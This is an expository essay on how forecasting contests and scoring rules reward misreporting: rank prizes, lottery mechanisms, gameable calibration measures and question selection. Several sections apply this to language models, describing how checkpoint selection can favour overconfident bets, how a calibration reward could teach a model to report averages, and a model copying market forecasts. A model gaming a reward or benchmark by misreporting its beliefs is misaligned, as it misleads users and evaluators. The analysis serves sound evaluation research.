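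The same thing happened in a contest about world events. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on 508 people who answered 71 yes-or-no questions at the start of 2022. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought other entrants were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He gave higher probabilities on the related questions than he would have on each one alone, since "last place was no worse than second". He thought he would have done much worse than average if Russia hadn't invaded.

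The entry form said that contestants couldn't gain by giving dishonest predictions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, objected under his pseudonym that this was "totally false". He was deliberately overconfident because the organiser had promised the winner "eternal glory". He added that he would have been honest if the organiser had asked for honesty.

These accounts establish that some skilled people deliberately misreport to win. They don't show how many do or how much it helps, because journalists interview the winners and seldom hear from people whose gambles failed. That makes Arfa's remark about the bottom of the table useful. Witkowski and colleagues raise another problem: contestants like Landgraf spend effort predicting their rivals that they could have spent predicting the events.

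### Adding more questions

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much contestants gain from distorting their forecasts. One simulated contest had five questions about numerical quantities, 30 fallible contestants, and a perfect forecaster who knew the true distribution for each quantity. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% with the best distortion of one answer, and 17.3% with the best distortion of two. These gains may be slightly inflated, since each is the best of many noisy estimates. The paper also describes incentives to avoid hard questions (see *Choosing which questions count*).

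In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting one answer helped much less. But even with 30 questions and 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster was less likely to reach the top five (about 10%) than a skilled forecaster who made overconfident predictions on five random questions (about 15%). Some unskilled forecasters also reached the top five about 15% of the time.

Aldous found a more extreme version of this in simulations where nobody tried to game the contest. He gave 300 contestants 100 questions and spread their typical errors evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

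His explanation is easiest to follow with 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 25 Brier points. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% for each event expects a worse score, 26, but with a standard deviation of about 1, so he beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. With hundreds of such people, the luckiest will win with a score of about 23. The best forecasters can't match that because they give nearly the same answers, so they all score close to 25.

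The paradox weakens if nobody is very accurate. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 10 or 15 points, the better contestants were more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors, but real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Metaculus has responded to criticism of prizes by saying that its contests should have enough questions to make the chance of winning with extreme positions negligible. It says more than 20 would probably be enough.

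This is largely right for independent questions. If 20 events are each as uncertain as a coin toss, a contestant who says 0% or 100% every time has to get at least 16 right to beat someone who always says 50%, and has a 0.6% chance of doing so.

Even small distortions can improve a contestant's chance of winning. If 300 contestants all say 50% on every question, each has one chance in 300 of winning. If one of them moves each report to 49% or 51%, she beats the others whenever she guesses at least 11 of the 20 outcomes correctly, which happens 41% of the time. (If many people do this, she has to move further from 50% to stand out.) But her forecasts differ from her beliefs by only one percentage point, which hardly matters to anyone who uses them.

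Correlated questions are a much more serious problem. Suppose a single election settles all 20 questions, and each of the two candidates has an even chance. Honest reports of 50% earn an average Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A contestant who answers every question as if one candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. Her expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest one, but if everyone else reports honestly, she finishes first half the time. Asking 200 questions about the same election wouldn't change this.

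Dividing the prize money according to the square of each contestant's summed relative score, as Metaculus does in its tournaments, would not remove the incentive to exaggerate either. If everyone reports 50%, nobody has a positive score. If one contestant instead reports 99% for every outcome that follows from one candidate's victory, she takes all the money when he wins. When he loses, her score is very negative, but she earns nothing, the same as if she had scored zero.

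Adding questions can make an honest forecaster less likely to finish first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a contest in which a single hidden coin toss determines whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of resolving Yes. One forecaster always reports two thirds, another always reports one third, and an honest one reports 50%. Under the log score, the honest forecaster comes first 18% of the time after 20 questions, but only 4% of the time after 100. With more questions, the results show more clearly which way the coin fell, so one of the other two forecasters is more likely to win.

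The 2022 contest had over three times as many questions as Metaculus' suggested minimum, but Kupyn still won with a bet on one event that affected many of them. An organiser therefore has to consider how many independent events the questions cover, as there may be far fewer events than questions.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Another approach is to change the rule for picking the winner. Witkowski and colleagues call a contest *strictly incentive compatible* if an honest report gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever she believes about the events and her rivals. They prove that no deterministic contest has this property.

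A deterministic contest always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes. Once the other reports are fixed, a forecaster's own report determines only which sets of outcomes make her win. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must have exactly the same chance of winning. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, reports of 91% and 99% were equally good. The theorem doesn't rule out contests in which honesty is as good as any other strategy. One such contest gives the prize to the first person who enters, but this gives forecasters no reason to think about the questions.

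The solution that Witkowski and colleagues propose is to use a lottery. The mechanism, which they call ELF (for Event Lotteries Forecasting), works as follows for one event and $n$ forecasters:

1. Score each report with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the squared error.
2. Start each forecaster with a $1/n$ chance of the prize.
3. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's score, divide the difference by $n$, and add the result to her chance.
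4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

If $S_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average of the others, her chance is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S_i - \bar S_{-i}\right).$$

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she does best by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the subtraction as a way to set payments. Dividing each score by the total would also produce chances that add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters would have a reason to lean toward unlikely outcomes.

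With beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Exaggerating no longer helps her, but it lowers her chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

For several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. Related events don't weaken the incentive to report honestly, just as they don't when an organiser pays in lottery tickets. However, ELF is bad at finding the best forecaster. With $n$ forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so in a contest with 100 people, even someone who predicted every outcome perfectly would win at most 2% of the time.

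A second mechanism, I-ELF, does better when the events are independent. It holds a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better forecaster has a slightly higher chance of winning each lottery, and this advantage adds up over many events.

The table compares the methods when two forecasters predict independent events that each have a 50% chance of happening. The better forecaster always reports 50%, and the other randomly reports 30% or 70%.

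| How the contest picks a winner | Better forecaster wins, 100 events | Better forecaster wins, 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| ELF | 52% | 52% |
| I-ELF | 66% | 90% |

The figures for the highest total assume that both forecasters stick to these reports, even though the prize gives them reason to change them. Even so, the lotteries are much less accurate at picking the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for two forecasters and one event. Under mild conditions, no strictly incentive-compatible contest can pick the better forecaster more often than ELF without sometimes favouring the worse one.

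I-ELF also no longer guarantees honesty when events are related. If all the lotteries depend on one election and there are enough of them, the forecaster with the best score on that election will almost certainly win the most lotteries, so I-ELF works like an ordinary contest. ELF keeps forecasters honest in this case, but Witkowski and colleagues show that no mechanism could reliably identify the best forecaster, because a hundred copies of one event contain no more information than one.

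Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but they note that the odds are hard to set. If better forecasts hardly improve the chance of winning, contestants have little reason to work on them. If the odds depend too strongly on beating the others, contestants again have an incentive to gamble.

### Choosing the best-scoring model

A developer who tests several language models on past events and keeps the one with the best score is running the same kind of contest. A researcher does the same by saving copies of one model during training (checkpoints) and keeping the best-scoring copy. Keeping only the top scorer is a rank reward, even if every model was trained on a summed reward and none learned to compete.

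Suppose ten models answer the 20 questions about the even-odds election, and eight of them report 50% on each. By chance, training has given the other two opposite biases, and each assigns a 90% probability to everything that would follow from a different candidate winning. One of these two is certain to come first, with an average Brier score of 0.01. But if its bias is equally likely to be right or wrong about the next election, its expected score there is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 expected for the eight models it beat.

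Paleka and colleagues describe this danger for benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. They imagine a model with information only up to September 2024 forecasting events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate an event's probability under each possible winner and average the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. But a forecaster would have a better chance of ranking first if it treated one election result as certain. If developers compare many models, the top scorer may therefore have won through overconfidence, and its score will probably overstate its ability.

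Paleka and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear" whether language models do this. One reason for doubt is that the models weren't very consistent, and a large bet on an election requires a model to assume the same winner in every answer. If it assumes one winner when forecasting student loans and the other when forecasting trade, the errors partly cancel and its total score varies less. Researchers could test for such bets by asking a model what it would predict if each candidate won. An honest model's ordinary forecasts should be averages of the two sets of answers, weighted by each candidate's chances. If nearly all of them match the answers for one candidate, even though the model gives both equal chances, it is betting on that candidate.

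Selection can also favour lucky models without any shared event, as in Aldous's simulations. The effect depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. In his model, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beats one with an error of 15 points in about three out of four 100-question contests. A developer choosing between two such models will usually pick the better one, but is more likely to pick a lucky one when choosing among hundreds of similar checkpoints.

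If developers build each new generation of models from the previous winner, a general tendency to pick one outcome and answer every question accordingly could spread. As long as different models pick different outcomes, one of them is likely to get lucky and come first each time. Selection wouldn't consistently favour a specific belief, such as that one party will win, because that belief helps only when the party wins.

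Lotteries like ELF wouldn't help much here, because they work by changing what a contestant wants to report, and a finished checkpoint doesn't adjust its answers to the rules of the contest. The developer needs evidence from more independent events. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models on several separate periods, and stress that the forecast date must change too, because otherwise a single election after that date could affect the outcomes in every period.

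Suppose a test covers ten periods, each depending on a different even-odds event. A model that bets everything on one outcome each time has about a 5% chance of beating an honest model. But if a developer tests 30 such models and they all bet independently, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will beat the honest model. A developer who compares more candidates therefore needs a test with more independent events.

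## Rewards for calibration over a batch of questions

A calibration reward makes the value of an answer depend on the forecaster's own answers to other questions, rather than on what other forecasters say, as a rank reward does. This can give her a reason to misreport one answer to improve the record of the others.

The usual measure is ECE. If the $k$th group of similar reports contains $n_k$ of the $n$ forecasts, their average is $\bar r_k$, and a fraction $f_k$ of the group's events happened, then

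$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar r_k - f_k\right|.$$

The gap in each group depends on all the reports in it. ECE is therefore not a sum with one term per question, and the additivity argument doesn't apply.

### Repairing the record

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three blocks of 100 questions, in which the forecaster learns each outcome before she answers the next question. The first block is about fair coin flips, the second is about events she knows won't happen, and the third is about events she knows will. If she is honest, she reports 50%, then 0%, then 100%. Suppose 56 of the flips come up heads. Her forecasts in the other two blocks are perfect, so her ECE is $\frac{100}{300}\times|0.50-0.56| = 0.02$.

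She can eliminate this error by reporting 50% on 12 of the events that she knows won't happen. The 50% group then contains 112 forecasts and 56 events that happened, which is exactly half, so her ECE falls to zero. (If the coin had come up heads fewer than 50 times, she could have done the same with events that she knows will happen.) The 12 false reports add 0.25 each to her total Brier score, so her average worsens from 0.083 to 0.093. Anyone who relies on one of those 12 forecasts will think that an event she knows won't happen has a 50% chance of happening.

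The forecaster can also do this with uncertain events. If she reports 50% on a question where her belief is 40%, she offsets a tenth of a head on average, compared with half a head for an event that can't happen. She therefore needs about 60 such questions, rather than 12, to offset the six extra heads. But each misreport adds only 0.01 to her expected Brier score, for a total of 0.6 points, compared with 3 if she uses impossible events. The smaller misreports would also be harder to notice.

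The incentive weakens as the number of questions grows, because chance variation in outcomes averages out. In the three-block example, an honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.013 on average with 300 questions and 0.0013 with 30,000.

### Random subsets and exaggerated uncertainty

A calibration measure is *truthful* if no strategy has a lower expected error than honest reporting. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that almost all existing measures were far from truthful. They used a version of the example in which the questions cycle through a coin flip, a certain non-event and a certain event. After each flip, the forecaster can immediately balance it by reporting 50% on whichever of the next two questions has the opposite outcome. Her final error is zero under ECE and several newer measures, while an honest forecaster's total error typically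 grows with the square root of the number of questions.

*Smooth calibration error*, one of the newer measures, replaces separate bins with weights that change gradually with the reported probability, so a small change in a forecast has little effect even if it would have crossed the edge of a bin. But Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster can still greatly reduce this error by misreporting on any long series of independent events, as long as no event's probability is close to 0% or 100%.

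Their remedy is to compute the smooth error on every possible subset of the questions and take the average. In the three-block example with 56 heads, this gives about 0.011 per question for the honest forecaster and 0.007 for the one who makes 12 false reports. Misreporting still helps, but it removes only about a third of the error, because many subsets include an extra head without the false report meant to offset it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that under their measure an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

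Random subsets don't help with every measure. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) studies *U-Calibration*, which measures the most that anyone who made decisions by following the forecasts could have gained by acting on one fixed probability throughout instead. It rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, even though it seems like a good way to make forecasts useful.

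Suppose 100 events each have a 25% chance of happening and another 100 each have a 75% chance. A forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, and 28 events in the first group and 75 in the second happen. For each event, one of her readers can buy a 26-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Following her forecasts, he buys no tickets for the first group and misses a profit of $2. He would have bought every ticket if he had assumed 50% for all the events, so U-Calibration counts the missed $2 against the forecaster.

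If she reports 35% and 65% instead, he buys every ticket and has no regret. Another reader, who pays 30 cents a ticket, loses $2 on the first group because of her misreport. But he would also have bought those tickets if he had assumed 50% for every ticket, so his loss doesn't count toward U-Calibration.

Qiao and Zhao propose a different measure, *step calibration error*. For every possible cutoff, it compares the number of events that happened among the forecasts at or below the cutoff with the number those forecasts implied. The error is the largest difference. In the example, the honest forecaster's error is 3, since 28 events happened in the first group and she expected 25. The exaggerated forecasts imply 35, so their error is 7. When Qiao and Zhao combine this measure with random subsets and the events are independent, the error from honest forecasting is within a fixed multiple of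 the error from the best strategy. They also prove that no complete measure that limits decision makers' regret in this way can be truthful in every case, although slight random variation in the events' probabilities largely removes the conflict.

### Why exact truthfulness is impossible

All of these remedies are only approximately truthful. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that a perfect one does not exist if the forecaster learns the outcomes as she goes along. Their theorem covers every measure that meets two basic requirements:

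- A measure is *complete* if the expected error of calibrated forecasts shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows.
- A measure is *sound* if the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts does not.

The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because a forecaster who says 50% for every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet her average Brier score stays at 0.25. A measure that gives everyone an error of zero is truthful and complete but not sound.

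The proof relies on a very unlikely outcome. Suppose the first 100 questions are about fair coin flips and the next 100 are about events that are certain to happen. If every flip comes up tails, an honest forecaster ends up with 100 forecasts of 50% for events that never happened and 100 correct forecasts of 100%, so her record looks badly miscalibrated. If she instead keeps saying 50% in the second half, she has 200 forecasts of 50%, and exactly half of the events happened. With enough questions, a sound and complete measure must give the second record a lower error. She can therefore get a lower expected error than by always being honest if she plans to misreport only when every flip comes up tails.

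This simple version assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the error. For the general proof, Gokul and colleagues start with a calibrated series of forecasts and replace them one at a time with miscalibrated ones. The expected error has to rise at some step. They then construct a series of independent events in which the forecaster must choose between the two forecasts from that step, and the honest one has the higher expected error.

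The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem to. The chance of 100 tails in a row is less than one in $10^{30}$, and the gain that the proof guarantees is similarly tiny. It leaves room for measures that are very nearly truthful, and Gokul and colleagues show how to build one:

1. Compute the smooth calibration error.
2. Subtract an allowance for bad luck, and count any negative result as zero.
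3. Add a small multiple of the average squared error, which is the Brier score.

In the three-block example, the honest forecaster's smooth error is 0.02, the same as her ECE. With an allowance of 0.1, it counts as zero. If the multiple is also 0.1, she scores 0.0083 and the forecaster who made 12 false reports scores 0.0093. The false reports were meant to hide bad luck that the allowance already covers, so they only add to the squared error. Both the allowance and the multiple shrink toward zero as the number of questions grows, which keeps the measure sound and complete.

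Without the allowance, the squared-error penalty wouldn't be enough to deter false reports. If we added a tenth of the Brier score to ECE, the 12 false reports would lower the ECE term by 0.02 and raise the Brier term by only 0.001. But the allowance also makes the incentive for honesty weak, because within it the only penalty for a false report comes from an ordinary proper score with a small weight. A forecaster who reports 65% whenever she believes 70% has a calibration error of about 0.05, which is within the allowance, so her only penalty is the squared-error term of 0.00025.

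### Forecasts submitted all at once

A forecaster who must submit every answer before she learns any outcomes can't use later answers to offset earlier errors, but she can still improve her ECE by making her forecasts less informative. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every report with the average of the reports never increases the error and often reduces it. The weather forecaster who says 30% every day is using this strategy.

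The effect is largest if only identical reports share a group. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, with no two alike. Each honest report is then in its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so the ECE is at least one third however many questions there are. Someone who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero. Wider bins reduce this problem but don't remove the incentive to report the average.

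Paleka and colleagues give an example in which forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance has an ECE of zero, because exactly one of the 100 is chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the favourites is chosen, so 20% of the events in her 10% group happen and none in her 0.5% group, and her ECE is about 0.01. Her forecasts are still more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, and she gave the new pope ten times the probability that the first forecaster did.

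Her ECE would also have been about 0.01 if an outsider had won, so she scores worse than the uninformed forecaster whoever wins. Over many conclaves, her error would nearly disappear if her beliefs were well founded, but she would only match him. A forecaster rewarded only for calibration therefore has no reason to find out who the favourites are.

A truthful measure is possible when the forecaster has to submit everything at once. Hartline and colleagues call theirs *averaged two-bin calibration error*. It works like this:

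1. Pick a random cutoff between 0% and 100%, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the reported probabilities, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, and divide by the square of the total number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible cutoffs.

If the events are independent, the expected error has two parts. One is the error that would remain if each outcome were replaced by the forecaster's belief, and this is zero when she is honest. The other comes from luck and equals

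$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i(1-b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is her belief on question $i$. The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however she sorts them into bins, so her reports don't affect this second part. With ECE, she can reduce the part that comes from luck by putting more forecasts in the same group, where good and bad luck cancel.

This argument fails if the forecaster sees outcomes along the way, because she can choose later reports to offset earlier luck. In the three-block example, the 12 false reports also reduce the two-bin error to zero.

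It also fails if the events are related. Suppose a forecaster believes that one candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election and her only rival has a 30% chance. If the forecaster reports 50% for both, the two forecasts always share a bin, the reports add up to 1, and exactly one event happens, so the error is zero whoever wins. Honest reports have an expected error of 0.042, because some cutoffs put them in different bins.

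### Calibration rewards for language models

As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to have used reinforcement learning to reward a language model for its ECE, or for any other calibration error computed over a batch of questions. The effects of such a reward can therefore only be predicted from theory. In ordinary training, a model answers each question without seeing the results of earlier ones, so it couldn't learn the repair strategy. The bigger danger is that it would learn to report something close to the average for every question. Because of this weakness, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a comparison of reward methods, reports ECE but doesn't use it to decide which method is best.

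Most rewards that researchers call calibration rewards score one question at a time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to answer a question and state its confidence, using a reward for a correct answer combined with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Under this penalty, as under the Brier reward that Turtel and colleagues used, the model cannot offset one report with another.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, came closer to training on ECE, but they used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model toward target outputs, instead of a reward. They sorted multiple-choice questions into bins by the model's confidence, measured its accuracy in each bin, and trained it to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy. A model could achieve an ECE of zero by giving each of four options a 25% chance, so they also trained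 it on the correct answers. The combination reduced ECE substantially, but this result doesn't show what a calibration target would do on its own.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests limiting ECE during reinforcement learning, so that training on some other reward couldn't make calibration much worse. This would probably be safer than rewarding low ECE, because a model that stays within the limit gains nothing by reducing its ECE further. But if training on the other reward raised ECE to the limit, reporting the average could still be an easy way to stay within it.

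Two recent methods make the reward for one answer depend on the model's confidence in other answers. They are meant to help people decide which answers to accept and which to check, so the order of the confidences matters more than their exact values. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks a batch of answers by confidence. Correct answers earn a reward and wrong ones a penalty, and both are larger for answers that rank higher. In a batch of six, the most confident answer gains or loses 2.45 points and the least confident only 0.17.

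The reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model earns the same for giving three answers confidences of 51%, 52% and 53% as for giving them 20%, 60% and 99%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this reward isn't proper, so it doesn't necessarily encourage calibration.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, use the batch to find the confidence threshold that lets a user accept as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate within a given tolerance, such as 5%. A correct answer earns a reward if its confidence is above the threshold and a penalty if it is below, and the reverse holds for a wrong answer. Rewards and penalties grow with the distance from the threshold. In tests on mathematics problems, a user could accept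 42.4% of the answers from a model trained this way with at most 5% errors, compared with 0.8% for a model trained with a separate Brier penalty on each answer.

That is a large improvement for the method's intended use, but the threshold reward doesn't favour honest probabilities. If one answer has little effect on the threshold, and that answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model earns the most, on average, by stating 100% confidence. Rodriguez and Rohrbach combine this reward with others, including one for stating a confidence that few other answers in the batch share. If a model believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right, but many other answers already have a stated confidence of 80%, that reward favours stating 83% instead.

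## Choosing which questions count

The additivity argument assumes a fixed set of questions, but on most forecasting platforms people choose which questions to answer. *Question selection* means influencing which questions, or which statements, count toward one's score. It can improve a forecaster's result even if she reports her exact belief every time she answers.

### What a blank costs

Suppose a forecaster can answer ten questions, and her belief $b$ is 0.95 on five of them and 0.6 on the other five. An honest report has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.0475 for each of the first five and 0.24 for each of the others. If she answers all ten, she expects an average of about 0.14. If she answers only the first five, and the platform averages over the questions she answered, she expects about 0.05. She then looks about three times as accurate, but she gives no forecast on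 the five questions she is least sure about.

Whether this works depends on what the platform does about the blanks.

| What the platform does with a skipped question | Expected average if she answers all ten | Expected average if she answers only the surer five |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the average | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Charges 0.20 | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| Charges 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Charges 1.0 | 0.144 | 0.524 |

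A plain average is the worst of these, because answering another question helps only if its expected loss is below her average so far. After answering the five questions she is surer about, she would make her average worse by answering one on which her belief is 0.9. Her best strategy is to answer only the question she is surest about.

A charge of 0.25 is what a report of 50% earns whatever happens. Since $b(1-b)$ is never above 0.25, an honest answer is never worse on average than a blank, and it is better unless her belief is exactly 50%. With any lower charge $c$, she does better to skip a question if her belief lies between

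$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-4c}}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{1-4c}}{2}.$$

With a penalty of 0.20, that range runs from about 28% to 72%. Her forecasts outside it are still honest, but she gives readers none for questions inside it.

Giving a skipped question the worst possible score also encourages people to answer, but their average then depends as much on how many questions they answer as on how well they forecast. With a worst score of 1, someone who averages 0.10 on nine questions and skips the tenth ends up with 0.19. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) proposes a penalty of this kind for every day on which a person has no active forecast, to reward people for answering early.

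The score for a blank can be as low as 0.20 when the platform fills it in with the median score of the other forecasters. Suppose the others have all read an article that one forecaster missed. As far as she knows, the article is equally likely to support a probability of 80% or 40%. The others then expect a score of either 0.16 or 0.24, which averages 0.20, while she expects a worse score of 0.24 if she answers with her own belief of 60%. She therefore does better to leave the question blank. Finding and reading the article would only give her the same expected score as the blank.

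If the others knew no more than she does, they would expect 0.24 too, and she would lose nothing by answering. A median fill-in therefore discourages people from answering questions that others understand better, and these needn't be the hard ones. *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, a forum comment, makes the same point about the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters. It says that superforecasters got the superforecaster median on any question they left blank, so they looked for questions on which they had an advantage in information or skill, including ones that others were ignoring.

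### Scores relative to other forecasters

If skipped questions receive the group's median score, most people would usually score better by skipping every question. On a yes-or-no question, the median score is the score of the median forecast, so someone who skips every question does as well as someone who submits the group's median forecast every time. That usually beats most of the group, because individual errors partly cancel out in the median.

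Metaculus had this problem with its old Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of the others. Most people had negative scores, which many found demoralising, and this put them off entering tournaments. Metaculus explained at the time that, in those tournaments, the days before a person's first forecast counted as zero, as if she had entered the median. To counter this, Metaculus multiplied a forecaster's reward by her coverage, the share of the time she had a forecast standing. Someone who expected to do slightly worse than the median could still gain by answering.

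Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has used a similar score. For each day, it subtracts the median Brier score from the forecaster's own, then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* calls the effect on the site's leaderboards "activity loading", since a small advantage on many questions can outweigh a large one on a few. Schuler and colleagues found that the score also depends on when people forecast. In their example, two people give a 25% chance to an event that happens. One forecasts on both days the question is open and gets a score of 0.5, where lower is better. The other waits until the second day and gets 0.25, although he had more time to learn the truth. Forecasters who doubt they can beat the median therefore have a reason to wait.

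In late 2023, Metaculus began to replace the Relative score with the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others. One very bad forecast lowers an average much more than a median. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, four people report 60% and a fifth reports 5%. A sixth person who also reports 60% can expect a Peer score of about +23, although her forecast adds nothing new. If she were scored against the median instead, she would get zero.

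In current Metaculus tournaments, which use Peer scores, a question is worth answering if the forecaster expects to beat the average of the others. Prize shares depend on the square of a forecaster's summed scores, so raising her sum from 100 to 110 increases her claim on the prize money by 21%. Metaculus says it squares the sum to encourage people to answer every question and start early. But people can answer every question without researching each one. Metaculus says they could get decent scores by copying the Community Prediction, the site's combined forecast, so it hides that forecast for the first part of many tournament questions.

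### Rewarding people who answer fewer questions

Metaculus also wanted to recognise people who study a few questions closely, which a sum of scores does badly. It first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, but the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it then required at least 30 answers, the top places went to people with 30 to 40. These were trial rankings, so the people at the top presumably weren't aiming for the threshold. Averages over fewer questions vary more, so the highest ones tend to come from people who only just qualify.

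The solution was to add imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40. Someone with five lucky answers at +60 each then averages only 7.5. This also changes which questions are worth answering. A forecaster who has averaged +20 on 30 questions has an adjusted average of 15, and another answer at +10 raises it to 15.25. Once she has answered 40 questions at +20, the same answer lowers her average to 19.8. She therefore gains from answering each of her first 40 questions if she expects to beat the other forecasters, but after that only if she expects to beat her own average.

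Metaculus acknowledged that this could discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It suggested letting people declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count toward their average. They could still choose the questions that suited them, but would have no reason to withhold forecasts on the others. It also suggested counting a question that someone joins late as a fraction of one. In its example, a forecaster with an average of +20 over 40 questions joins another halfway through and does as well as usual, but gets only +10 because the first half counts as zero. Dividing her new total of 810 by 41 would lower her average to about 19.8, but counting the late question as half and dividing by 40.5 keeps it at 20.

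### Adjusting for difficulty

An organiser can also let people choose their questions and then correct for how hard those questions were. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a person's average Brier score depends on the events she chooses, so it can overstate or understate her expertise. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe corrections ranging from standardising the scores on each question to *item response models*, which psychologists developed for comparing school students.

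Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted these models to forecasts. Their simplest version is

$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ gave to what happened on question $j$, converted to a scale with no upper or lower limit. The question's easiness is $\mu_j$, the person's ability is $\theta_i$, and $\lambda_j$ is how much ability helps on that question. The rest is noise. Since the model estimates $\mu_j$ from everyone's answers, a good forecast on a question that everyone got right adds little to a person's estimated ability.

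The correction can fail if people skip the questions they would do badly on. Suppose a specialist on Japan answers only questions about Japan, which other people find neither easy nor hard. Her excellent answers will raise the model's estimate of her general ability. Merkle and colleagues had data on 1,593 people and 199 questions from the Good Judgment Project, but they analysed only 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions, partly because their method assumes that gaps in the data can be ignored, which they thought unlikely to be true of the full set.

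ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with one another and with human forecasters, began with a stricter rule that required every model to answer all 1,000 questions in a round within 24 hours (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). The researchers treated a missing answer as the model's error. If the question was generated from a dataset, they filled the gap with 50%. If it came from a prediction market or forecasting site, they used the crowd's forecast on the due date, so that models couldn't gain an advantage just by copying that forecast from the website.

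That second fill-in rewarded leaving market questions blank for any model that couldn't beat the crowd, and nearly all models couldn't. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None did reliably better after he corrected for the number of tests. But models don't seem to have exploited the rule, since Karger and colleagues report that the top ones gave valid answers to every question.

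A model can get much the same benefit without leaving a question blank by copying an existing forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 largely copied the market forecasts that ForecastBench included in its prompts. It gave the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions and typically deviated by half a percentage point. Copying would have been a good strategy for most entries. Dominus calculated that ForecastBench's own baseline models did much better with the market price than without it, but would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged.

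ForecastBench now assigns 500 questions a round. Models released at different times answer different questions, so it adjusts every score for difficulty even though forecasters don't choose their questions. On each market question, its main leaderboard subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. For dataset questions, it estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. According to Dominus, a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench enters a forecast of 50% for any it skips. (ForecastBench may still fill in the market price on market questions, as it used to, because a reference entry called the Imputed Forecaster matches that price on every one.) Either way, a model can skip so few questions that it has little to gain from choosing among them.

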